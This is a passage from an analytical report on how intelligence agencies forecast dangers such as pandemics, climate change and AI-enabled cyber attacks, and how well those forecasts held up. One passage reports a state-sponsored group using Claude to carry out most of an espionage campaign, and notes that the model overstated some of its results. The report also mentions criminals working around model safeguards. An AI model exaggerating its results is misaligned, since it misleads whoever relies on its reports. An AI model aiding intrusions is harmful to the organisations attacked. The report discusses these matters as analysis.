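| Steady progress | Infections would fall from 34 to 15 per cent of deaths, as countries grew richer and medicine improved | Very unlikely |
| Progress stymied | AIDS would spread through India, China and the former Soviet Union, and drug resistance would outpace new drugs | More plausible, but also unlikely |
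| Deterioration, then limited improvement | Ten worse years, led by AIDS, then uneven gains | Most likely |

The first scenario came from a 1996 study for the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO). More pessimistic epidemiologists had no long-range forecast of their own, so the drafters built the second scenario from many smaller studies.

The drafters got the sequence right. AIDS deaths peaked at about 2 million in 2004 and had fallen by roughly two-thirds by 2019. But the scenario they ranked last came closest to the overall result. The WHO attributed 18 per cent of deaths in 2019 to infections and related conditions and 74 per cent to non-infectious diseases, compared with the 15 and 73 per cent forecast in the 1996 study.

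The drafters rejected the study partly because it had AIDS deaths peaking at 1.7 million in 2006, although 2.3 million people had apparently died of AIDS in 1998. The United Nations' later estimates imply that the 1998 figure was too high. The drafters had cautioned that all such data showed only broad trends, but they still used it to dismiss what turned out to be a good forecast. In their defence, few people in 2000 expected AIDS drugs to become cheap or rich countries to pay for them. Warnings like theirs also encouraged a response that produced part of the improvement.

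"The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States", a National Intelligence Estimate published in January 2000, gave very little space to its most important warning, the US Institute of Medicine's opinion that the next major threat might be "a previously unrecognized pathogen". The next sentence begins "Barring that" and turns to AIDS, hepatitis C, tuberculosis and influenza. The estimate's most likely scenario also assumed that no deadly and highly infectious new disease would appear. The 20 years it covered ended in January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in China.

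### What the disease warnings changed

The estimate had more effect on AIDS policy than on preparations for a pandemic. When the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center circulated the estimate, it noted an April 2000 Washington Post report that the Clinton administration had formally determined that AIDS threatened national security. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, disagreed. International Information Programs' *AIDS May Be Most Serious Health Threat in Recorded History* (2001) shows David Gordon, the National Intelligence Officer who had overseen the estimate, still arguing to American ambassadors in Africa that AIDS was a security threat.

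In 2003 President George W. Bush announced a $15 billion programme against AIDS abroad. Doctors, campaigners and African governments had demanded help for years, so the estimate was one of many influences. The NIC's later work on the disease was less accurate. In 2002 it forecast that 50 to 75 million people in five countries would have HIV by 2010, including 20 to 25 million in India, but India turned out to have fewer than 3 million.

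The agencies kept warning about pandemics. *Global Trends 2025*, the NIC's long-range forecast from 2008, described a new respiratory disease that would probably emerge where people live close to animals, such as in parts of China. The Annual Threat Assessment of January 2019 warned that the United States remained vulnerable to a large outbreak.

The government made some preparations over these years, but they are hard to trace to an estimate. Bush ordered a national plan for pandemic influenza in 2005, reportedly after reading a history of the 1918 epidemic. Hospitals used masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government then failed to replace most of them. An international index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness in October 2019, but COVID-19 then killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

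The warnings were correct but gave officials little reason to act in any particular year. Nobody could have predicted when the next pandemic would start, but the analysts could have given a rough yearly probability, which a budget official could have weighed against the cost of masks. A 3 per cent yearly chance, for example, amounts to about a 46 per cent chance over 20 years.

### The climate assessment of 2008

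The NIC began planning a paper on climate change in 2006. In April 2007 Anna Eshoo, who chaired a House intelligence subcommittee, asked the DNI for an NIE on the subject. The NIC instead produced a National Intelligence Assessment, which the agencies coordinate as they do an NIE, and finished it in June 2008. Thomas Fingar, then the NIC's chairman, presented a public summary to Congress in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (Fingar 2008).

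The work had four stages:

1. The NIC took its climate projections mainly from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews published climate research. It mostly used the middle of the IPCC's range.
2. Two research centres with university ties estimated the effects on water supplies, coasts and general vulnerability in about 60 countries.
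3. Regional specialists judged how well each country would cope.
4. Intelligence analysts worked out the consequences for American security up to 2030.

The agencies assessed the political and security effects of climate change, but did not evaluate the climate science. They concluded that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state collapse by 2030. They expected it to worsen poverty, social tension and weak government, and said it could contribute to conflict, more probably within countries than between them. The United States might benefit slightly at first from better harvests, but storms would threaten military bases, refineries and two dozen nuclear facilities on its coasts.

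Fingar told Congress that the agencies had low to moderate confidence in these judgements because of a "cascade of uncertainties". Suppose, for example, that each of the first three stages has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, before the intelligence analysts have made any judgement of their own.

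Fingar accepted that if the IPCC was wrong, "then what follows is wrong". In a 1974 study, CIA staff had relied heavily on one school of climatologists, at the University of Wisconsin, and wrongly warned that a cooling climate would cause famines. By 2008, analysts could use the IPCC's review, which thousands of scientists had contributed to and the American government had checked and accepted.

### The objection that this is not intelligence work

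Two House committees questioned Fingar in June 2008. The transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (2010), contains a thorough argument about whether intelligence agencies should do this work. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, asked what spies or intercepted messages had contributed. Fingar answered that the agencies had used no secretly collected information. Hoekstra called the project "a waste of time" and thought the State Department could have done it. Darrell Issa, another Republican, feared it took analysts away from work on terrorism and weapons. He also argued that the analysts would have predicted much the same problems if the world were cooling.

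Fingar conceded part of this. He told the committees, "We can't steal Mother Nature's intentions," and he wanted other agencies to do the climate research. But he argued that analysts who knew particular countries, economies and armies could see consequences that climate scientists would miss. He also argued that where a fact came from mattered less than whether it improved a judgement. He added that Congress had asked the intelligence agencies for the paper, and that he did not know whether it had asked the State Department.

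Fingar's reply justifies using intelligence analysts, but Hoekstra identified something only the agencies could have added. He asked whether anyone had tried to find out how Russia or African governments were planning for a warmer climate, and nobody had. Finding out foreign governments' private plans is normal work for intelligence agencies, and Congress would have learned more from those plans than from another summary of public research.

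All 16 agencies then in the intelligence community also agreed to keep the assessment classified, although it drew on unclassified sources. Fingar said that publishing a list of badly governed countries would make it harder to work with those countries. Members of both parties asked for the assessment's release, and Hoekstra did so because he expected readers to see how little the agencies had added.

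### The climate estimate of 2021

The NIC's *Implications for US National Security of Anticipated Climate Change* (2016) again used the IPCC's reports as a baseline without evaluating them. On the day the paper came out, President Obama ordered departments to take climate change into account in security policy. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

The first full NIE on the subject followed an order from President Biden in January 2021. In October the National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) set out three key judgements for the period to 2040:

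- Countries would probably argue more over who should cut emissions and who should pay, and compete for the minerals and technology of clean energy.
- Physical effects would probably worsen disputes between countries, notably over the Arctic, water and migration. There was also a growing chance that one country would try to cool the planet on its own.
- Poorer countries would suffer most, and some would become less stable. The drafters named 11 of particular concern, including Pakistan, Iraq, Haiti and North Korea.

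The first judgement was an advance on 2008 because it concerned what governments would do, a subject on which the agencies have real expertise.

The climate estimate gives a separate confidence level for each link in its argument. It adopts government scientists' high confidence in global temperature projections and moderate confidence in regional ones. It assigns moderate confidence to its judgments about the pace of the move away from fossil fuels, and low to moderate confidence to those about how climate effects would harm American interests. Readers can therefore see that the doubt is mainly about the politics. The estimate also lists four developments that would change its conclusions, such as a breakthrough in fusion power.

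The public text records no dissent, and Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases climate change national intelligence estimate* describes the findings as the consensus of all 18 organisations. Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence, told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that "there are no naysayers; there's no doubt". However, the agencies had little confidence in several of the judgements they agreed on.

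The drafters reached agreement partly by setting some views aside. They wrote that they did not rely on the small minorities of scientists who think climate change is not happening or who think it threatens human existence in the near term. A commentary in Just Security criticised the estimate for leaving its warning of "massive" effects on the United States to the last paragraph, and for overlooking how people add to their own risk, for example by moving to the coast.

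It is too early to score most of the forecasts. The drafters expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The year 2024 was the first to exceed that level, although the long-term average was still below it. The drafters also noted that India had set no date for reaching net-zero emissions, but 11 days after publication India chose 2070.

The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House released climate papers on the same day as the estimate. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Two months later, the Annual Threat Assessment left out climate change for the first time in more than a decade. Senator Angus King asked Tulsi Gabbard, the DNI, whether she had ordered the omission. She said that she did not recall doing so and that the report focused on the most direct and serious threats. Nobody has published new evidence that led the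 agencies to think the danger had shrunk. An omission is harder to challenge than a changed judgement because analysts do not have to give reasons for it.

### The origins of COVID-19

In May 2021 Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to reconsider how the pandemic began. In the resulting report, ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the agencies judged that the virus was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. Most thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. They could not agree on whether the first person caught it from an animal or through research in Wuhan, though all of them considered both explanations plausible.

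| Date | Natural origin more likely | Research-related origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC (low confidence) | FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI (moderate), Energy Department (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI, Energy Department, CIA (low) | Apparently one |

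The definitions matter here, as they did in the 2007 Iran estimate. The analysts counted any infection a researcher caught while collecting animal samples as a laboratory-associated incident. That would include a scientist who caught the virus from a bat in a distant cave, although many people take "lab leak" to mean an escape from a building.

The agencies used most of the techniques that reformers had recommended after Iraq. In June 2021 analysts spent two days checking each report against both explanations. They found that most of the reporting fitted both, and they did not believe the rest. They then argued the two cases in a debate, and the NIC put the draft through four rounds of outside review.

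Evidence should change the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Suppose an analyst starts at 3 to 2 in favour of a natural origin. A report that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1, so even a hundred such reports would leave the odds at 3 to 2. A colleague who starts at 2 to 3 would also stay there, so the two could read all the same reports and still disagree.

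Analysts who favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 pointed to earlier epidemics that began in animals, and to the huge number of farmers, hunters and traders who handle wildlife. Those who favoured a laboratory origin emphasised the risks of coronavirus research, poor safety practices and the location of the first known cases in Wuhan, where the research took place. These arguments mostly concern how likely each explanation was before anyone looked at the outbreak itself.

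Samples from the earliest patients could have distinguished between the explanations, as could a virus more than 99 per cent similar to SARS-CoV-2 found in an animal or a laboratory freezer. The closest known relative was about 96 per cent similar. China controlled most of this evidence and obstructed the search for it. A WHO panel of scientists without access to secret files faced the same obstacle. In June 2025 it reported that the available evidence favoured an animal source, but that it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not supplied the data.

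In January 2025 the CIA changed its position and judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely, in a statement printed by The Washington Times (2025). The change did not rest on new evidence, according to Spectrum News 13 (2025). U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes an NIC memorandum of 17 January, three days before Trump took office, that already included the change. This timing suggests that the change was not political, though some people suspected it was because the CIA's incoming director, John Ratcliffe, had long favoured the laboratory explanation, as Fortune (2025) noted. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained the memorandum through a lawsuit. According to the memorandum, the agencies also planned a new panel of outside experts, but there is no public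 sign that it ever met.

Politicians have been much more certain than the analysts. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. In June 2026, shortly before leaving office, Gabbard released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci had influenced the assessments, according to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026). Fauci had led the government's infectious disease institute, which funded coronavirus research in Wuhan through a grant. The South Asian Herald reported that he has denied wrongdoing and that the agencies have not issued a new joint judgement.

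The released papers show that officials consulted Fauci but also kept him at a distance. ODNI's index lists an email of 14 July 2021 about his recommendations. Five days later, an official discussing possible outside reviewers wrote "Not Fauci" (ODNI, 2026). Another of the documents, a May 2020 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that the Wuhan institute had the means to produce such a virus. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* makes clear that the paper left open whether the institute had done so.

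In November 2026 a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's position that it could not release more, according to *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026). He considered the reports readable even with the sensitive parts removed.

### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

On 20 January 2026 the British government published a security assessment of the loss of nature abroad, *Global Biodiversity Loss, Ecosystem Collapse and National Security*. It names no authors, but newspapers attributed it to the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body of senior officials that oversees Britain's main intelligence assessments. Like the American climate papers, it combined published science with judgements about food, migration and conflict.

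The British officials judged that every ecosystem critical to the country's security was on a path to collapse, meaning a permanent loss of its normal functions. They saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent in British usage) that coral reefs in South-East Asia and the northern conifer forests would start to collapse from 2030. Rainforests and mangroves might follow from 2050. Britain imports about 40 per cent of its food, and the officials thought it unlikely that the country could maintain its food security if such losses led countries to compete for food.

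The government had planned to publish the paper in autumn 2025, but the prime minister's office reportedly held it back because it was too negative. The government released it after Green Alliance, an environmental group, made a freedom of information request. The Times then reported that officials had cut starker warnings from the public version. Scientists could still examine the version Britain released, whereas the American assessment of 2008 stayed secret.

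### What makes outside science safe to borrow

The agencies used outside research most successfully on climate, because the IPCC had already done the hardest part. It had gathered the research, debated it in public, rated its confidence in the findings and obtained governments' approval. Intelligence analysts could start from its results without judging between scientists. They had no such body for disease, so they made their own choice between experts. They rejected an optimistic model in favor of a set of unconnected worries, and the model did better than they expected.

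In the COVID-19 case, outside scientists could not supply the evidence a government was withholding. The people who knew most about coronaviruses also often had professional or financial ties to the research under suspicion, so officials had to weigh expertise against independence when choosing reviewers.

AI has elements of all three cases. International expert panels now review the research, but the field changes much faster than the climate, and its experts disagree far more widely than climate scientists do. Companies hold much of the decisive evidence, such as tests of unreleased models. The agencies could require access to that evidence more easily from an American company than from China.

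Setting aside minority views, as the climate drafters did, would be risky in an estimate on AI. Leaving out the few climatologists who deny warming or expect imminent extinction changed little, but leaving out AI researchers who think loss of control is likely, or those who think it far-fetched, would decide much of the answer in advance. Drafters could instead start from two or three scientific positions, name the experts who hold each one, and work out its security consequences separately.

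## Britain's assessments of AI and cyber attack

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published three intelligence assessments of how AI will change cyber attacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026. Readers can already check many of the forecasts in the first two against what has happened. The analysts covered only cyber attacks, a danger much older than AI, so they could be more specific than people asked to assess every danger that AI might worsen.

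The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and helps organisations protect their computer systems. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with academic research, public sources and what companies tell them. Tech Monitor reported that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second assessment, called it a declassified intelligence assessment. The published versions of the first two assessments do not say who requested them or record any dissent. They also do not cite individual reports, so outsiders cannot tell which judgements depend on secret information.

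### The British probability scale

British analysts choose from seven terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives an approximate range for each:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
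| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its bands, whereas the American bands meet at their edges, so a British analyst who puts the odds at 22 per cent has to round up or down. A 40 per cent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, and the British scale has no separate term for exactly even odds. Readers who take "realistic possibility" to mean a small chance will underrate the danger. "Remote chance" covers everything up to 5 per cent, so the British scale is no better than the American one at separating rare disasters from very rare ones.

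The government prefers to express probability in words because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. It rates confidence separately as low, moderate or high, based on the information analysts have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last of these matters most for AI, because good evidence about current models can be out of date within months. But the NCSC's analysts gave no confidence ratings in their first two assessments. In 2025 they warned that "technical surprise is likely" without saying which of their judgements a surprise would change.

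### The assessment of January 2024

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out less than three months after Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It covered how AI would affect cyber attacks over the next two years, but not attacks on AI systems themselves. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used.

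British analysts divided attackers into three groups by skill and attacks into five stages. For each group at each stage, they estimated the "uplift", or how much AI would add to what the attackers could already do. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled criminals and activists |
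|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

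AI helped the most with deception by people with little skill. Many attacks begin with phishing, in which a message tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Language models remove the spelling and translation mistakes that often give these messages away.

The analysts expected AI to help less with malicious software, because making it still took human expertise. They thought it "highly likely" that only attackers who were already capable would gain. This seems to conflict with their own table, in which novices gain more from AI tools than organised criminals do. Perhaps they meant that novices would still have little ability after a moderate improvement, but they did not explain.

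The analysts thought more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely" before 2025. They expected the main obstacle to be a lack of good examples of malicious software to train models on. They saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states had enough examples to train a model to write malware that security filters would miss.

Ransomware criminals lock a victim's files, and often steal them too, then demand payment. The analysts judged that AI would "likely" add to this threat within two years, because these criminals often first get into a network through phishing. The analysts were "almost certain" that skilled groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay.

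All of this depended on the assumption that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period. The analysts stated this assumption and wanted it kept under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malicious software and exploit unknown flaws. Stating the assumption follows the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, which tell analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. It also improves on the American missile estimate of 1995, whose drafters presented similar assumptions as findings. But the NCSC defined transformative AI only as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society, which is too vague to establish when the assumption has failed.

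### The assessment of May 2025

Fifteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* focused more on software flaws than on phishing. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find such flaws and write code to exploit them.

The 2025 assessment replaced the table with a looser ranking of attackers. In its forecast, only highly capable states with money, expertise and good training data would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups were "almost certain" to use or adapt commercial and freely available models. It was "highly likely" that skilled criminals would try to get around the safeguards on those models and rent out the resulting tools, which would help novices. The assessment covers crime in general and does not mention ransomware by name.

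The analysts were most confident in their judgement about known flaws. When a software maker discloses a flaw and issues a fix, attackers race to exploit the flaw before organisations install the fix. The time between disclosure and first attack had already shrunk to days, and the analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further.

When attackers exploit flaws even a few days sooner, organisations can be exposed for much longer. Suppose an organisation installs updates every 30 days, and software makers disclose flaws at random times in between. If attackers need ten days to start using a flaw, the organisation is exposed to it for about 7 days on average. If they need only two days, the average rises to about 13. The analysts expected faster exploitation to increase the threat to critical infrastructure, such as power and water, especially where the machinery had weak security.

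Britain's assessors thought it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced cyber attacks by 2027, so skilled people would still have to take part. But they expected attackers to keep automating parts of the work.

AI would also help defenders, but unevenly. The analysts saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI tools for defence by 2027, and therefore an "almost certain" divide between systems that kept pace and a large number that did not. If defences lagged or stayed as they were, there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers. This is a good conditional forecast because it gives the odds. British guidance warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" leaves the likelihood of Y unclear.

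They also widened the subject to include AI systems as a new way into an organisation's network, which they had excluded in 2024, and warned that developers might put a fast release ahead of security. Differences between the two papers may therefore reflect the wider scope rather than a greater danger.

### What happened next

Six months after the second assessment, the American AI company Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it had detected in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. The model overstated some of its results,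 so the attackers had to check them.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. In May the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates, according to *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

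That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found that Mythos could exploit flaws at a level that models improving at the earlier rate would have reached about seven months later. Epoch could not tell how much Mythos had helped people find flaws in practice. Seven months is nearly a third of a two-year forecast, so a single model could remove much of the warning time that an assessment offers.

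| Judgement | Date and wording | What happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 2024, "almost certainly" | Attackers use AI widely, but nobody has measured its share of the harm | Plausible but unproven |
| Advanced uses appear before 2025 | 2024, "unlikely" | Anthropic detected the first reported campaign of its kind in September 2025 | Held |
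| Attackers need good training data for advanced uses | 2024, "highly likely" | A state-sponsored group used a commercial model | Overtaken in 20 months |
| Finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant use | 2025, "highly likely" | Mythos Preview made it the main concern within a year | Held |
| AI shortens the time from disclosure to use | 2025, "almost certainly" | Agencies report that it has, without figures | Probably held |
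| Fully automated advanced attacks appear by 2027 | 2025, "unlikely" | People still made the main decisions in the 2025 campaign | Not yet settled |

The analysts were right about what AI would do for attackers, but less reliable about where the ability would come from. In 2024 they treated data as the main barrier. In 2025 they expected AI to help skilled attackers find unknown flaws, if those attackers could adapt or build a model for the purpose. The leap came instead from a commercial company's model. The company held that model back, whereas the analysts had worried that developers would release theirs too soon.

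The judgement on automation shows how a forecast can be correct and still mislead. A planner who read in 2025 that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" might have pictured people doing most of the work for another two years. Six months later the public learned of an operation in which people had done perhaps a fifth of the work or less. The analysts had also predicted that attackers would automate parts of the process, but they did not say how large those parts might be. A forecast of AI's share of the work, or of how many human decisions an operation would need, would have been much more useful.

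The first judgement in the table is the hardest to check, even though the analysts were almost certain of it. By December 2024 the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* said criminals were already achieving the increase in volume and impact, in nearly the same words as the forecast, but the NCSC was confirming its own prediction. The incident counts are less clear. Reported attacks rose from 1,727 in the NCSC's review of the previous year to 1,831 in the year to August 2026, but the incidents it helped with fell from 429 to 337, and those it classed as nationally significant fell from 204 to 80. The later figures come from an article by The IT Nerd (2026) on Britain's warning about AI-powered ransomware.

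Reports rose slightly while the number of serious incidents fell by more than half. This does not refute the forecast, because victims do not report every attack, the NCSC decides which incidents to help with, and there might have been even fewer serious incidents without AI. But the analysts wrote in 2024 that more numerous, more complex and more damaging attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. By that test, the latest British figures are mixed. The ransomware judgement is also hard to refute, since any contribution from AI, however small, would make it true.

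### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes alliance issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand each had one signatory, and the United States had two, from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The statement is three pages long and addresses the leaders of organisations more than their technical staff.

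The agencies predict that frontier models will exceed what industry currently expects and will transform both attack and defence. The next sentence is the document's best known: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies also warn that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months.

They asked leaders to do five practical things:

- connect fewer systems to the outside world, and isolate those that do not need a connection;
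- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support;
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check identities more strictly;
- rehearse their response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies admitted that none of this advice was new. They also urged organisations to use AI to find flaws and detect attacks, and told boards to treat cyber security as a business risk. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, links the warning to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) reproduces the joint text for American readers.

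The agencies that signed have access to extensive intelligence, but their statement is not an estimate. They gave no probabilities, confidence levels or evidence, and did not consider how they might be wrong. They did not explain who expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations, or by how much. An estimate usually leaves policy choices to its readers, whereas most of this statement is advice.

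Those choices suit the warning's purpose. A chief executive deciding whether to replace an old payroll system does not need to know whether the odds are 60 or 80 per cent, and six agencies in five countries would have taken longer to agree on a figure. But the agencies did not identify any event that should happen within months, so nobody can later check whether the warning was right.

Events since June offer some support. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These numbers suggest that AI has become much better at finding flaws in practice, which Epoch was unsure about in June. But experts had not yet seen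 a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may be finding the flaws first, or the attacks may come later.

### How soon such an assessment goes out of date

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), looks ahead to 2028. In the agency's annual review, published around the same time, officials judged it "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That judgement is easier to check than the 2024 judgement on ransomware, because it specifies a type of attack, a type of target and a date. Investigators would still have to establish that AI powered the software.

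In 2024 the analysts had called highly capable states the best placed to use AI. In November 2026 Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, was also more specific about the attackers, naming China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), left out the probability: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". A "highly likely" event has a chance of 80 to 90 per cent, which leaves at least one chance in ten that it will not happen. The CIA's 2002 public paper on Iraq similarly omitted the phrase "we judge". The consequences here are far smaller, but the public is more likely to remember the headline than the probability scale.

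British policy has shifted in line with the warnings. Martin describes a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. In a trial on government networks, AI systems found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The assessments may have helped justify this spending, but Mythos Preview and a series of damaging attacks on companies would have justified it anyway.

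The new programmes also fill a gap in the analysis. In 2024 the analysts wrote that AI would offset some of the danger it created by improving defence, but that more research was needed to work out how much. The NCSC has since studied defence with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes this work. By November 2026 the NCSC believed that defenders who invested enough would keep a structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can change them. An assessment that covered only attackers would have missed this, just as American senators missed half of the comparison before the Gulf War.

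The NCSC's analysts assessed only one danger, so they could give separate odds for each step of an attack, and readers can see where they went wrong as well as how often. The NCSC published the assessment, which let organisations without security clearances act on it. Because the forecasts had dates, the analysts could not claim that a failed one had merely not come true yet, although "to 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. The next assessment would be easier to score if the analysts forecast things that someone counts, such as the average number of days between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use.

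The NCSC has replaced its assessments after 15 and 18 months, before each two-year forecast ran out. That was still too slow for the 2025 paper, because its picture of automation needed revising after six months and its view of where new abilities would come from after eleven. A yearly revision would be a sensible minimum. The analysts could also list in advance the events that would trigger an early revision, such as a developer withholding a model because of its hacking ability. Even a new assessment may not stay current for long. In early December 2026, about a month after the annual review, the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

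## What US intelligence has told Congress about AI

No NIE on AI risk is publicly known. One may still exist, since the government classifies most estimates and the DNI has an AI task force. The agencies' main public statements on AI come in the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires by law. The NIC prepares it with the rest of the intelligence community, and the heads of the main agencies present it at hearings in March. It covers every threat to the country, from drug cartels to nuclear missiles, so it covers each one far more briefly than the NCSC covered AI and cyber attack.

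### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the agencies were worried mainly about misuse. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), an article comparing three years of assessments, quotes them describing AI as "moving into its industrial age". They expected economic benefits and disruption, and thought AI might help China or Russia develop new materials and chemical weapons. They also warned of widespread deepfakes, misinformation and AI-generated computer viruses, according to CDO Magazine. They used an official probability word in one forecast, that governments were "likely" to use generative AI and other intrusive technologies against their critics abroad over the next several years.

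Officials gave examples at that year's hearing. Avril Haines, then the DNI, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine. William Burns, then the CIA director, said extremists in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. A State Department intelligence official said generative AI would make it easier for groups with few resources to interfere in elections.

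In 2025 the agencies wrote more about rival states. They judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, Dawn reported. They also thought China's army was likely to use language models to create fake news and imitate real people. According to Defense One, the agencies mentioned Russian deepfakes but didn't explain their purpose or effects. They paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones.

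### The assessment of March 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives AI more prominence. AI and quantum computing share a chapter, which comes before those on armed conflict, space, cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction. But the AI part of that chapter is under 400 words long, in a document of more than 30 pages.

Most of those words concern competition and war. The assessment called China "the most capable competitor" and said the country aimed to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. It cited China's large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing number of foreign partners. It said AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which it described as a significant shift in modern warfare. It also said AI could help design weapons, affect both attack and defence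 in cyber operations, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

Two sentences concern human control. One is that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". The other is that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before they are widely deployed. Both are advice. They include no estimate of how likely people are to lose control, and no description of the systems of concern or what might follow.

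The AI section contains no official probability words, although elsewhere the drafters used "likely", "probably" and "almost certainly" on nearly every page, even for the number of al-Qaeda's members. They gave no confidence levels on any subject. The judgement about China's ambitions was "almost certain" in 2025 but was stated as fact in 2026. That change is defensible, because China announced a 2030 goal in 2017. But the drafters did not say whether China was likely to succeed, which matters more to a president and is much less certain.

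The public text also has large gaps. Defense One pointed out that the agencies no longer discussed AI's role in disinformation, election interference or repression, which they had covered in 2024. It noted that the Trump administration had since closed a State Department office that worked on the problem and pressed social media companies to stop moderating content. The agencies did not explain the omission, just as they had not explained leaving out climate change in 2025.

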